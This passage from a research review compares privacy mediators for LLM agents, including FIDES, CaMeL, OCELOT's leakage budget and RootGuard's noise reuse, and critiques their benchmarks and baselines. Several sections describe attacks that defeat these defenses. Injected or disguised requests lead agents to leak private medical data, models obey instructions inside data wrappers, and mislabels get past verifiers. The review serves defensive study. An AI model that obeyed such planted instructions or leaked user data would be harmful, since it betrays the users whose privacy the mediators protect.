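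Another limit is that FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. Its labels track data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, a site can learn a user's subscription plan from the help page the agent opens. Blocking such inferences would mean forbidding nearly every outside call once the agent has read something private, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

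The FlowSeal paper, which didn't test FIDES, dismisses it for a different reason. It asserts that the agent's own model enforces all of FIDES's policies, which would leave FIDES open to disguised requests like Emily's. This appears to be a mistake, because ordinary code checks the labels in Costa and colleagues' design. If Mark's record listed its permitted readers, and the confidentiality policy applied to every outgoing message, FIDES would block anything derived from the record from being sent to Emily, however she worded her request. It would also block a harmless reply that the model wrote after reading the record. FlowSeal's isolated model can let the harmless reply through, but its judgments are sometimes wrong.

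### Can a wrapper make a model ignore instructions?

OCELOT does less to incoming text than FIDES or CaMeL. It puts each tool result inside a fixed wrapper that marks it as quoted data, then passes it to the remote model. Xie and Li call this a structural defense. They say the wrapper strips the text of authority, so that the text can't set goals or authorize actions no matter what it contains.

The part about authorizing actions is true. A web page can't authorize a tool call in OCELOT because the mediator checks every call the model proposes, with or without the wrapper. Whether the part about setting goals is true depends on the model. The model receives the wrapper and its contents as one stretch of text, and no outside mechanism makes it treat them differently, so it ignores a quoted instruction only as far as it has been trained to. Xie and Li cite CaMeL in support of their wrapper,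 but CaMeL's planning model never receives the outside text.

Xie and Li's own measurements also suggest that the wrapper does not fully prevent quoted text from influencing the model. If it did, no injection attacks should succeed, but they succeeded in 3.8% of cases, and in 4.6% on a set of 200 human-labelled agent runs with realistic personal data. They attribute these cases to private data that leaves inside otherwise legitimate messages. But an injected instruction can put private data into a message only by changing what the model writes, which the wrapper was supposed to prevent.

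It is also unclear how much the wrapper contributes to the low figure. Xie and Li removed six components in turn to measure the effect of each, but the wrapper wasn't one of them. When they removed the rule that treats unlabelled text as highly sensitive, injection success rose to 12.7% even with the wrapper in place.

Other researchers who have studied this kind of marking don't regard it as a guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that such techniques generally rely on what a model has learned. Kolluri and colleagues call them heuristic, and cite a study that defeated one combination of trained defenses every time and broke 12 other probabilistic defenses about as easily. A mediator should still use a wrapper, because it adds almost no overhead and probably lowers the odds of an attack succeeding. But its designers should assume that the model will sometimes obey text inside the wrapper,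 and rely on the check of outgoing messages to catch the result.

### Replacing outside text with fixed fields

Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewall for incoming messages removes the outside text instead of marking it, and passes on only a fixed set of fields. Suppose a hotel's agent writes that a room costs about 145 euros a night from March 15 to 18 and that the user must book within the hour. A language model copies the price and dates into their fields, and ordinary code checks that the price is a number and that the range consists of two valid dates. The firewall gives the assistant a placeholder instead of the hotel's name, and restores the name when the assistant replies.

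The format has no field for general remarks, so the pressure to book within the hour doesn't get through. Even if the hotel's agent tricks the language model into copying out an instruction, the code has no field to put it in. CaMeL and FIDES protect their planning models in a similar way, and FIDES's yes-or-no answers are the extreme case of a closed format.

The code checks only whether a value has the right form. A hotel can still quote a price it won't honor, and the converter can mistakenly enter a wrong price that looks valid. A correctly formed question about the user's travel dates may also request more information than the booking needs, which is why Abdelnabi and colleagues pair this firewall with another that limits what the assistant knows. The two firewalls reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 about as much across travel, real estate and insurance combined as in the travel tests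 alone.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* provides little evidence about the firewall that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested, although it presents its own as the same one. It describes a filter that classifies outgoing messages, whereas the original converts incoming ones, and its tests ran with the companion firewall switched off. Its results were much worse, with 54% to 64% of protected items leaking under its disguised attacks and only 25.1% of harmless tasks completed.

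The firewall's main limitation is the range of tasks it can handle. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that it can't serve a general assistant whose job is to read web pages, because no list of fields covers what a web page might contain. For a request such as "summarize this article and send it to my manager," it is better to hide the article from the planning model. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the harness sends it to the manager the user named. The article's author may be able to distort the summary but can't change who receives it.

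## Can it limit what many harmless messages reveal together?

A mediator can correctly approve every message and still let the messages together reveal a secret. In the earlier example, the hotel, the taxi app and the airline each held harmless records, but the combined records showed who was having regular hospital treatment. ToolMinimize and PrivacyChecker judge messages one at a time, so neither would detect this kind of leak. OCELOT keeps a running total of leakage for each task and stops the agent from exceeding a fixed budget. This requires a unit for measuring how much a message reveals.

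### Counting leakage in bits

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 16 clinics a user attends and thinks each is equally likely, so a first guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Then a weather query mentions the north side of the city, which has eight of the clinics, and the chance rises to 1 in 8. A taxi booking shows that the appointment is on a Thursday, when only four of the eight are open. A pharmacy search names a drug that only one of those four prescribes, so the attacker now knows the clinic even though no message named it.

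Min-entropy leakage measures this in bits, where each bit doubles the chance that the attacker's best single guess is right. If $S$ is the secret and "view" is everything the attacker has seen, then

$$\text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{\max_s P(S=s \mid \text{view})}{\max_s P(S=s)}$$

The weather query leaked one bit, the taxi booking leaked one, and the pharmacy search leaked two. Together, these four bits were enough to identify the choice among 16 options.

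### How OCELOT keeps a running total

For each kind of task, OCELOT has a signed rulebook, which Xie and Li call a rubric. It lists the protected fields, the recipients that need them, the permitted ways of reducing them and how many bits each counts against a budget, which the rulebook also sets. If several rulebooks fit a message, OCELOT uses the highest bit counts and the smallest budget. If none fits, it can only redact or delete.

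Each outgoing message then goes through five steps:

1. **Label.** A local model with 9 billion parameters divides the message into pieces. It labels each piece with the protected field it might reveal and whether the recipient needs it, then proposes what to do: keep it, make it vaguer, replace it with a template, redact it or delete it. The model can't approve anything.
2. **Bind.** A verifier made of ordinary code checks the format of the labels and the rulebook's signature. If the model skipped a piece that the tool's schema marks as sensitive, the verifier adds it at the highest risk level. It also applies the proposed changes itself, so the version it prices is the version that goes out.
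3. **Validate.** The verifier checks the labels against the rulebook's patterns and makes sure the recipient still gets what the task requires. It also puts four randomly chosen questions about the message to the model in a separate session, and rejects the labels if the answers contradict them.
4. **Cost.** The verifier looks up the price of each piece, using the highest one if the piece might belong to several fields. A separate probability calculation, the audit, can reject the message if the price looks too low.
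5. **Commit.** If the message fits within the remaining budget, the verifier records its cost in a tamper-evident ledger and sends it. If not, it tries stronger reductions, and if none of them works it blocks the message or asks the user.

Paraphrasing isn't among the permitted changes. Xie and Li argue that a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the task needs also keeps the leak.

The cost of a message depends on who receives it. If $c_i$ is the price of piece $i$ and $z$ is the recipient's trust class, then

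$$\text{cost} = \mu(z) \times \sum_i c_i$$

The multiplier $\mu(z)$ is 1 for a required service, 2 for a semi-trusted recipient and 4 for an adversarial one. It doesn't mean that an adversarial recipient learns four times as much, only that the budget runs down four times as fast. Over a whole task, the costs must satisfy

$$\text{cost}_1 + \text{cost}_2 + \dots + \text{cost}_k \le B$$

In the flight example, the budget $B$ is 4.0 bits. The request to the remote model and the fare search use none of it. The purchase sends the airline the traveler's legal name (1.2 bits) and date of birth (1.4 bits). Because the airline is a required service, these are multiplied by 1, so the purchase uses 1 × (1.2 + 1.4) = 2.6 bits and leaves 1.4. Sending the same record to the semi-trusted search broker would use 5.2 bits, more than the whole budget. Xie and Li use these values only as placeholders, and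 they don't assign one to the payment token, which would have to fit into the remaining 1.4 bits.

### Two different guarantees

Xie and Li prove that recorded costs never exceed the budget $B$. The total starts at zero, and the code refuses any message that would push it above $B$. The proof depends only on addition and the integrity of the ledger, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls the labelling model.

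A budget of 4.0 bits would keep an attacker's real chance of guessing a secret from rising more than 16-fold, but only if the amounts deducted from the budget are high enough. Xie and Li can only estimate those amounts by experiment.

For each combination of field and reduction, the researchers collected at least 500 examples and had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, try to infer the secret from the reduced text. They gave each combination a leakage value high enough to cover what the better guesser gained in 95% of cases, then tested these values against two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

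| What OCELOT did to the detail | Price high enough, original models | Price high enough, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Made it vaguer | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Replaced it with a template | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Redacted it | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Deleted it | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All releases | 96.6% | 92.1% |

In about 8% of releases, the stronger models inferred more than OCELOT had counted. The excess was small, averaging 0.06 bits. Adding a safety margin averaging 0.18 bits raised coverage to 95.3%. The ledger doesn't count that margin, but this hardly matters because the excesses are so small and rare.

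More importantly, attackers can choose their own models. Coverage fell by 4.5 points when the guessers improved, and Xie and Li expect it to fall again against models better than those they tried. The 95% target also applies to each step separately, so by their formula, the guaranteed confidence for a whole sequence drops by five points per step and reaches zero after 20 steps. They reply that the per-step estimates are conservative in practice, and the small excesses support this.

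### What OCELOT achieved

Xie and Li ran OCELOT and five other defenses on 500 synthetic tasks averaging 14 steps, and on four other benchmarks. PrivacyChecker and FlexGuard, a content filter, judge each message separately. The monitor estimates leakage but doesn't prevent it. Leakage here means what the two stronger models could infer from everything sent to recipients other than required services. How fairly the five other defenses represent their kinds is discussed in the next section.

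| Defense | Average leakage, 500 tasks | Tasks completed, 500 tasks | Runs above 4 bits | Secrets guessed by four colluding recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 bits | 80.5% | 16.4% | 33.6% |
| PrivacyChecker | 1.97 bits | 86.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |
| FlexGuard | 2.13 bits | 87.4% | 41.3% | 61.3% |
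| Leakage monitor | 2.84 bits | 89.8% | 52.6% | 71.5% |

A leak of 0.31 bits multiplies the attacker's chance of a correct guess by about 1.2, while 2.84 bits multiplies it by about 7. OCELOT also had the lowest leakage and the highest task completion on each of the other four benchmarks.

The budget explains only part of this. When Xie and Li added a ledger to the monitor, so that it blocked messages once the budget ran out, leakage fell to 1.42 bits, but task completion also fell, from 89.8% to 78.4%. OCELOT with fixed rules in place of its trained model leaked less (1.07 bits) and completed more tasks (81.9%), because it could make a detail vaguer instead of blocking the message. The rest comes from the trained model, which was rewarded during training for proposals that the verifier would accept and that used as little of the budget as possible.

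To test long tasks, Xie and Li joined AgentLeak scenarios into sequences of up to 50 steps. Leakage under PrivacyChecker, FlexGuard and the monitor grew roughly linearly and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. Under OCELOT, it leveled off near 1 bit. CaMeL leaked only slightly more but refused 58.3% of the tasks, while OCELOT completed 82.6%.

A single budget should help most when recipients collude. OCELOT counts messages to all recipients against the same total, so an attacker can't get a larger budget by spreading a secret over several recipients. Collusion still helped in practice, though. One recipient alone guessed the secret in 1.2% of cases, while eight recipients that pooled their messages guessed it in 11.9%, which is still far lower than with most of the alternatives.

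These results might overstate OCELOT's performance, because the rulebooks that determined how heavily it counts each disclosure also generated the 500 tasks. Xie and Li therefore also tested it on the 200 real agent runs from their injection tests, labelled by three people who hadn't worked on the rulebooks. Leakage doubled to 0.61 bits and task completion fell to 85.4%, but OCELOT still did better than the other defenses on both measures. Among the types of task it hadn't trained on, OCELOT did worst on medical ones, because they often imply a sensitive fact without stating it.

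The checks added 18.3% to the time an agent needed and used 1.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The median delay was 0.2 seconds per message, compared with 2.7 seconds for GuardianAgentFlow.

### What does a 1.4-bit date of birth mean?

A century has about 36,500 days. If an attacker considers them all equally likely, an exact date of birth reveals $\log_2 36{,}500$, or about 15 bits. OCELOT's example counts it as 1.4 bits. A leak of 1.4 bits would raise the attacker's chance of guessing the date from 1 in 36,500 to about 1 in 13,800, but the airline receives the exact date.

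The 1.4 bits is a placeholder, so the figure alone isn't evidence. Replacing it with 15 bits doesn't help, because that exceeds the 4.0-bit budget and the agent could never buy a ticket. The 1.4 figure would be correct only if the airline already had a 38% chance of guessing the date.

The bits probably refer to much shorter lists. When Xie and Li calibrate how many bits a disclosure counts for, the guessing models choose among values listed in the rulebook, and the audit allows at most 16 values for any one variable. Picking the right entry from a list of 16 is worth exactly 4 bits. If the calibration lists are about that short, a bit measures progress on a test question, and the 4.0-bit limit doesn't mean that a stranger's chance of learning the user's birthday rises at most 16-fold. The bits would still be useful for comparing defenses on the same questions.

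OCELOT's ledger counts 2.6 bits for the airline's record, but the measured leakage for the same purchase is zero because that measure excludes everything sent to required services. The 0.31 bits in the results therefore describe only what other recipients could infer. This is a reasonable way to measure over-sharing, since the airline needs the name and date, but classifying more recipients as required would improve the score without improving privacy.

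Min-entropy also undervalues rare facts. Suppose one person in 100 has a certain disease. An attacker's best guess about a stranger is "healthy," which is right 99% of the time. A message proving that the user has the disease raises that accuracy to 100%, which counts as less than 0.02 bits. Xie and Li avoid this by treating all values as equally likely unless told otherwise, so the same message counts as one bit. When they recalibrated with realistic frequencies, coverage changed by at most 1.2 points. But coverage compares the bits assigned to a message with the measured leakage, and for a rare disease both would shrink together, so this test wouldn't detect the problem.

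The budget also resets with each task. Four tasks with the same recipients would allow 16 bits in total, enough to reveal an exact date of birth even if it counts as the full 15 bits.

### Overruns that the theorem seems to rule out

Xie and Li removed OCELOT's components one at a time, and three of the removals caused budget overruns, although under the theorem the recorded total can't exceed the budget whatever the model does.

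| Removed part | Leakage | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 bits | 0.0% |
| Patterns the labels must match | 0.94 bits | 2.1% |
| Sensitive fields added from tool schemas | 0.71 bits | 1.3% |
| Highest-risk treatment of unlabelled text | 2.18 bits | 14.3% |

None of these removals affects the final check on the total, so the recorded total must still have stayed within the budget. Presumably "over budget" here refers to measured leakage, as it must for systems like PrivacyChecker, which keep no ledger. Without the third safeguard, a protected field that the model failed to label could go out unchanged while the ledger recorded too little or nothing for it, so leakage could exceed the budget even though the recorded total did not.

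On this reading the theorem still holds, but it guarantees less than it appears to. Xie and Li present the absence of overruns in 22,585 runs as confirmation of the theorem. If they counted measured leakage, that absence is an experimental result that depends on the verifier catching what the model misses. The model matters less here, since the version with fixed rules had no overruns either.

Attacks designed to slip a wrong label past the verifier succeeded 1.7% of the time on the synthetic tasks and 4.1% of the time on the real ones. These successes suggest that gaps in a rulebook can cause leaks, although Xie and Li write that such gaps can only make OCELOT too strict. A sensitive phrase can pass as harmless if the model mislabels it and no pattern matches it.

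### Do leaks build up in ordinary use?

Two studies from October 2026 cast doubt on how much leakage accumulates when nobody is trying to collect private details. In one, by Guo and colleagues, a test platform called AgentCIScope gives agents tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and a travel site. Each task has a contract listing what the agent may share and what particular people mustn't receive. A detail counted as protected only if a model judged its disclosure inappropriate from three points of view: someone very protective of their privacy, a pragmatist, and someone who rarely worries about privacy. In a sample of protected details, a human reviewer agreed with 94% of the labels. The task instructions never ask for private details but often invite them, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing.

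Guo and colleagues had 12 agents attempt 936 tasks five times each. They sorted each agent's tasks by number of steps and compared the shortest fifth with the longest. For most agents, the average share of protected details that leaked differed by less than 5%. They conclude that leakage depends more on how an agent decides what to disclose than on how long it has been working.

Repetition mattered more than length. The share of tasks that leaked at least once in five attempts was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than the share that leaked on the first. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share rose from 49.4% to 68.7%. An assistant that writes the same kind of report every week has many chances to leak, and OCELOT's budget would reset each time.

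The other study, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, followed teams of agents for 20 turns and recorded when a protected value first appeared in something they wrote. It used 485 scenarios in two versions each, for 970 runs. The value appeared in 311 runs. It first appeared in the first turn in 19 of them, in the second or third turn in 188, between the fourth and the tenth in 35, and after that in 69. Two-thirds of first disclosures had happened by the third turn.

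The study also tested whether secrets could be pieced together. In 179,098 checks, a judge model tried to infer a secret value from text that didn't disclose it, taken either from one channel or from a pair of channels or agents. The judge reported 550 successes, but a manual review rejected them all. Most involved a wrong value or no real evidence, and in 60 cases a single agent's text had already contained the value.

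These results seem to contradict Xie and Li, who found leakage rising steadily under most defenses, but the three studies measured different things.

| | OCELOT tests | AgentCIScope | *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as leakage | Any rise in the chance of guessing a secret | A protected detail reaching someone who shouldn't have it | The first appearance of one chosen value |
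| What the length test compares | Successive steps of the same run | Short tasks with long tasks | The same run after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 turns |
| Hints that add up | Counted | Not counted | Tested separately, at most two sources at a time |

AgentCIScope measures the share of protected details that leak, not the number. A short task that leaks one of two details therefore scores the same as a long task that leaks three of six, although the long task leaks three times as many. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tracked only one value per run, so once a run had disclosed it, later messages could not add to the measured leakage. The timing of disclosures also depended on the script, because turns that asked an agent to confirm a detail disclosed the value 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn.

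The search for pieced-together secrets was also limited because the two versions of each scenario differed only in the protected value. The rest of the scenario couldn't indicate which value was correct, so any clue had to come from how the agents used the value. Real secrets are also connected to other facts. For example, a stay near a cancer hospital every third week is evidence of a diagnosis even if no agent has read the medical record.

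Xie and Li's test probably errs in the other direction. They built long tasks by joining separate scenarios, and each new scenario gave the agents more private data to disclose, so a steady rise isn't surprising.

The evidence suggests that most leaks in ordinary use are plain disclosures, often made early, that a good check on individual messages could stop. A running total of what has been revealed is more useful against someone who collects messages over time, or when the facts in a task are closely related.

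### Do limits on each agent add up?

If every agent in a chain keeps within its own leakage limit, the chain as a whole might still leak too much. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a formal bound for this case. Each of $N$ agents holds its own secret $S_i$ and passes an output $O_i$ to the next agent, and an outsider sees only the last output. They measure leakage as mutual information, written $I$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a secret, whereas min-entropy leakage considers only the best guess. If agent $i$ reveals at most $\varepsilon_i$ about its own secret, they show that the last output can reveal no more than this about all the secrets together:

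$$2^{N-1}\varepsilon_1 + 2^{N-2}\varepsilon_2 + \dots + 2\,\varepsilon_{N-1} + \varepsilon_N$$

If five agents each have the same limit $\varepsilon$, the total could reach $31\varepsilon$. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage by early agents grows exponentially along the chain and that limits on individual agents aren't enough.

But this is only an upper bound, and their own assumptions give a much lower one. Let $J_i$ be everything that output $O_i$ reveals about the first $i$ secrets, and write $S_{<i}$ for the secrets of the earlier agents. Then

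$$J_i = I(O_i; S_i) + I(O_i; S_{<i} \mid S_i) \le \varepsilon_i + J_{i-1}$$

The first term is agent $i$'s leakage about its own secret, which is at most $\varepsilon_i$. The second is what its output reveals about earlier agents' secrets. That information reached agent $i$ only through the previous output, so this term can't exceed $J_{i-1}$. Applying the inequality along the whole chain gives a total of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_N$, or $5\varepsilon$ for five equal agents. The published proof gives $31\varepsilon$ because it adds the earlier agents' leakage again at every stage.

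The experiments don't show the exponential growth either. On medical questions with the model LLaMA-7B, average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. That average measures how much each agent revealed about its own secret, which the theorem assumes is already limited. So individual agents leaked more in longer chains, but the figures don't show that passing outputs along amplified the leaks. Training the agents to reveal less cut the five-agent figure to 0.14, while correct answers fell from 87% to 81%. This training requires access to the models' weights, which a mediator in front of a commercial model doesn't have.

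The reassuring sum also applies only when the secrets are independent and an outsider sees only the final output. A mediator often sends different messages about the same secret to different recipients, and then separate limits can fail completely. If one message contains a PIN encrypted with a random key and another contains the key, each reveals nothing about the PIN alone, but together they reveal it. The amount a message counts toward the limit therefore has to depend on what has already gone out. Xie and Li try to do this by calibrating the amounts on sequences of disclosures, with a joint amount for pairs of details known to be closely related. A combination that nobody anticipated could still be given too low an amount.

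### Giving the same answer every time

Some private numbers are still useful when slightly wrong. For example, a mediator can add random noise to a patient's blood sugar reading before a diagnostic service sees it. But if it adds fresh noise each time the service asks, the service can average the answers and get close to the true value. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding noise to each basic value once and reusing the result. Its system, RootGuard, also calculates any derived value from the noisy ones. If a service asks for height, weight and then body mass index, RootGuard calculates the index from the noisy height and weight, so the third answer reveals nothing new.

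The noise satisfies metric differential privacy, which requires that similar inputs produce similar outputs. For a noise method $M$, any two possible values $x$ and $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$, and any set $T$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in T]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and better protection. Anything calculated only from the noisy values has the same protection, however many questions the service asks. Adding separate noise to derived values is riskier, because some formulas magnify small differences. For $1/x$, with $x$ between 1 and 100, two nearby values can become about 100 times easier to tell apart.

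Anshumaan and colleagues tested repeated questions with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each value. With fresh noise in each answer, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the values fell from 21.8% after one question to 6.2% after 16. When the attacker also used population statistics, it fell from 10.2% to 3.2%. With RootGuard, the error stayed the same because every repeated question gets the same answer.

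RootGuard's noisy values were also more useful for diagnosis. On eight medical formulas, with data from a US health survey, its results were off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise, again at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Its score for errors in patients' risk classes was 7.0%, compared with 15.7% for fresh noise. Where a formula has three classes, a miss by one class counts as half an error. Both methods had the same total privacy budget, but fresh noise had to divide it among several answers per value, while RootGuard used it all on one, so each of RootGuard's answers contained less noise. RootGuard's advantage grows with the number of questions only because the total budget grows too, and RootGuard must set that total before the first question arrives.

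RootGuard can't help when the recipient needs the exact value, as an airline does with a date of birth. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that other software has already found every sensitive value, but the detectors described earlier often miss some. Reusing noisy readings could also let two services work out that they have the same patient, because both would receive the same unusual set.

Mediators that generalize instead of adding noise could adopt the same rule. If one recipient learns that a user is in their thirties and another learns that the user is between 38 and 45, the two can combine what they know and conclude that the user is 38 or 39. If the mediator had given both recipients the first range, they would have learned nothing more by combining their information.

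## How far do the test results support the claims?

The teams that build privacy mediators also run most of the tests, and each chooses its own tasks, metrics and competitors. Two papers can therefore report very different results for what appears to be the same system.

### What the main benchmarks measure

Each of the 493 cases in PrivacyLens starts from an inappropriate flow of information, such as a therapist telling a friend about a patient. In one case, a therapist named John asks his agent to email Sarah, a psychologist, a summary of their discussion about therapy methods. The agent has searched John's notebook, which holds general notes on the methods and notes from a session with his patient Emily. The agent writes the email, and a judge model checks whether it reveals Emily's treatment.

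The leak rate is the share of cases in which the agent's message reveals something sensitive. An agent that sends an empty email never leaks, so PrivacyLens also scores helpfulness from 0 to 3. Wang and colleagues report a second leak rate that counts only helpful messages. The earlier tool calls in each case are fixed in advance, so PrivacyLens tests what an agent writes but not what it chooses to open. It also doesn't include an attacker.

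*AgentDAM* (2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent works on functioning copies of websites. The agent receives a task and some of the user's data, and an evaluator checks each action for leaks. The benchmark applies strict data minimization, so an action counts as a leak if it includes private data that the task doesn't need. Yang and colleagues used 222 of the benchmark's tasks but tested only the text that agents proposed to enter in forms, without running the websites.

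ConfAIde tests whether a model can judge when sharing a secret is appropriate. Most of its items involve a single decision. Xie and Li included it because it should suit OCELOT's competitors, which are filters that judge one message at a time. AgentDojo measures how often an agent carries out instructions planted in the data it reads. An attack can succeed there without revealing anything private, for example by making the agent send a payment.

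### Why the scores don't convert

Mediator papers report leak rates, privacy costs or bits, and an improvement in one may not appear in the others. Suppose a mediator deletes the cancer hospital's name from the weather query but leaves the street address and ZIP code. ToolMinimize's privacy cost falls by 40%, from 10 to 6. The leak rate stays the same if the judge still labels the address sensitive, because each case is counted only as a leak or not a leak. The number of bits also stays the same if the weather company can find the hospital from the address.

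A leak rate gives a phone number the same weight as a cancer diagnosis. A privacy cost has no maximum, so it depends on how many details a scenario contains. A measurement in bits depends on the list of possible secrets the attacker starts with.

One experiment can yield different leak rates, depending on whether items or runs are counted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports an attack on PrivacyChecker in which 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked, but 48.0% of the runs leaked at least one item. The method of averaging also affects the results. In Li and Xu's main comparison, ToolMinimize lowered the average privacy cost from 11.68 to 0.59, a fall of 95%, yet they report a reduction of 73.6%. They probably averaged the percentage reductions for each scenario and counted scenarios with no initial cost as 0%.

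### PrivacyChecker in five papers

PrivacyChecker, the prompt that makes a model judge each flow of information before writing, appears in five papers with five quite different results.

| Paper | What ran as "PrivacyChecker" | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The original prompt | PrivacyLens, eight models, no attacker | Leaks in 7.3% to 24.2% of cases |
| Li and Xu | A gate that blocks calls containing critical data | 60 scenarios, nearly all with critical data | 3% of scenarios kept valid, complete arguments |
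| Xie and Li | A filter with "default per-release thresholds" | 500 synthetic tasks | 86.1% of tasks completed, 1.97 bits leaked |
| *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* | An advisory check on live accounts | One disguised attack | 34.7% of items leaked |
| Yang and colleagues | An adaptation of the prompt to another model | 453 PrivacyLens cases, no attacker | Leaks in 18.4% of cases |

Wang and colleagues claim over 75% less leakage "without task performance loss." Leakage fell that much for only one of their eight models, and helpfulness fell for all eight, by 0.03 to 0.24 points. These losses are small, but the claim is still too strong. Wang and colleagues measured the reduction in leakage against an agent that already had a privacy prompt, which makes the result more impressive than the same percentage against an unprotected agent. On CultureBank, a much smaller test, one Qwen3 model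 leaked more often with PrivacyChecker than without it (36.4% compared with 16.7%). The percentages imply only about 24 cases, so this may be chance.

The configuration in Li and Xu's paper made the 3% result certain before any test ran. Their version can only block messages, and 97% of their scenarios contain the critical data that triggers a block.

Xie and Li's results varied widely by task. With the same version of PrivacyChecker, leakage ranged from 0.72 bits on ConfAIde to 4.83 bits on AgentLeak's multi-agent scenarios. Task completion ranged from 72.9% on AgentDojo, where agents also face injected instructions, to 89.4% on ConfAIde. The 86.1% figure therefore applies to one set of tasks. It also can't be compared directly with Li and Xu's 3%, because the two papers define success differently.

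In the FlowSeal paper's live test, 48.0% of runs leaked under attack. Wang and colleagues had found leaks in 5.3% to 8.7% of cases on the same test platform, with real Gmail and Notion accounts and no attacker. The attacker was the main difference between the two tests. Other differences, including the choice of scenarios, may have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

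In the run that the paper describes in detail, PrivacyChecker approved the disclosure. The attacker's page presented it as legitimate coordination of medical care, and the judging model accepted that description. The paper emphasizes that PrivacyChecker only advises the agent and can't block a message, but a binding verdict would also have let this message through. Wang and colleagues had warned that ambiguous contexts could mislead the method, but they didn't test this.

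Yang and colleagues come closest to confirming Wang and colleagues' original result. Their adaptation of the method leaked in 18.4% of cases, compared with 31.1% for the same model with a privacy prompt. This 41% reduction is near the bottom of the 39% to 80% range that Wang and colleagues reported. The method seems to work, but its benefit depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues' mediator, GuardianAgentFlow, leaked in 16.6% of cases, less than two percentage points better. Using both together lowered the rate to 14.8%. Wang and colleagues' method looks much stronger here than in the papers that turned it into a different kind of filter.

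### Did OCELOT beat the systems it names?

Xie and Li compared OCELOT with five defenses named after published work. At least three of them don't match the originals.

Xie and Li cite *AgentDAM* as the source of a monitor that estimates how much each message improves an adversary's guess about a secret. But *AgentDAM* describes itself as a benchmark, as do Li and Xu, Yang and colleagues, and the FlowSeal paper. Xie and Li appear to have built the monitor in the comparison themselves. They also report using 1,142 scenarios from the benchmark, while Yang and colleagues count 246 tasks in it. Xie and Li may have created variants of the original tasks, but they don't explain the difference.

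They describe FlexGuard as a filter based on contextual integrity. According to *FlexGuard* (2026), it is a content moderator, a model that rates how risky a text is. It assigns a text $x$ a score

$$\hat r(x) \in [0,100]$$

and whoever deploys it chooses the threshold above which to block. The score depends only on the text, with no separate input for the recipient or the task. A date of birth in the same words would get the same score on its way to an airline as on its way to a search broker. Contextual integrity requires exactly that distinction. Xie and Li may have written the recipient into the text, but then the result depends on their adaptation.

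Xie and Li's account of PrivacyChecker has a similar problem. They say they used its default thresholds, but PrivacyChecker, which Wang and colleagues developed, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each flow and has no threshold. They also say that its verdicts can't make a detail less exact, but the original prompt tells the model to replace a forbidden detail with a general summary.

The tested versions of CaMeL and RTBAS are closer to the originals, but Xie and Li had to fit OCELOT's three classes of recipient into two. They treated required services as trusted and all others as untrusted, which put an ordinary company that only keeps its records in the same class as an attacker. A system that can only release or refuse a detail would refuse more often as a result. This may have lowered both CaMeL's task completion and its leakage. Xie and Li say they followed the original authors' recommendations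 where a system lacked a way to express trust.

The comparison therefore shows that OCELOT did better than Xie and Li's versions of several common designs, but not that it beats *AgentDAM*, FlexGuard or PrivacyChecker as published. Their statistical tests put the probability of a chance result below one in a thousand for each comparison, but such tests can't detect whether a competitor was set up badly. Xie and Li avoided this problem when they tested OCELOT with parts removed, and leakage rose with every removal. But none of those tests removed the running total or the ability to make details vaguer. The evidence for these two features comes from comparisons with their "AgentDAM" monitor, so it depends partly on how well they built it.

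Other papers also test their own versions of competing systems. Li and Xu's table includes a version of AudAgent that leaves privacy cost at 11.68, the same as with no protection. They label it "detect," so it apparently reported problems without preventing them, although the real AudAgent can block an action.

### Tasks and labels from the same team

Many of the test tasks are synthetic, and some are based on the same rules as the mediator. OCELOT's rulebooks generated its 500 main tasks, supplied the training labels and defined what counts as a useful message. A model could therefore score well just by learning patterns in the rulebooks.

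Xie and Li tested this objection by retraining OCELOT without one rulebook at a time, then running it on tasks that used the missing rulebook. Leakage rose from 0.31 to 0.39 bits. When they left out a whole category of tasks, it rose to 0.52 bits on average and 0.74 in the worst category, while task completion fell from 91.3% to 86.8%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the wording of particular rules. But the rulebook omitted from training was still in force during the test. A task with no rulebook would be harder, because OCELOT can then only redact or delete.

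Their test on 200 real agent runs answers the objection more directly, because the independent annotators also judged whether each task had succeeded. The annotators' agreement on whether a recipient needed a detail was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Xie and Li had required at least 0.80 when they validated their rulebooks. Whether the recipient needs a detail is the central question for a mediator, and careful annotators disagree about it fairly often.

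Li and Xu checked their labels by having GPT-4o and Claude annotate 35 tool calls. The models found averages of 5.3 and 7.6 private items per call, compared with 3.4 in Li and Xu's labels, so they conclude that they had not inflated the problem. This supports their count of private items, but not their judgment of which ones a tool needs. The privacy cost still fell by 89.1% on the 50 scenarios for which they hadn't tailored their rules.

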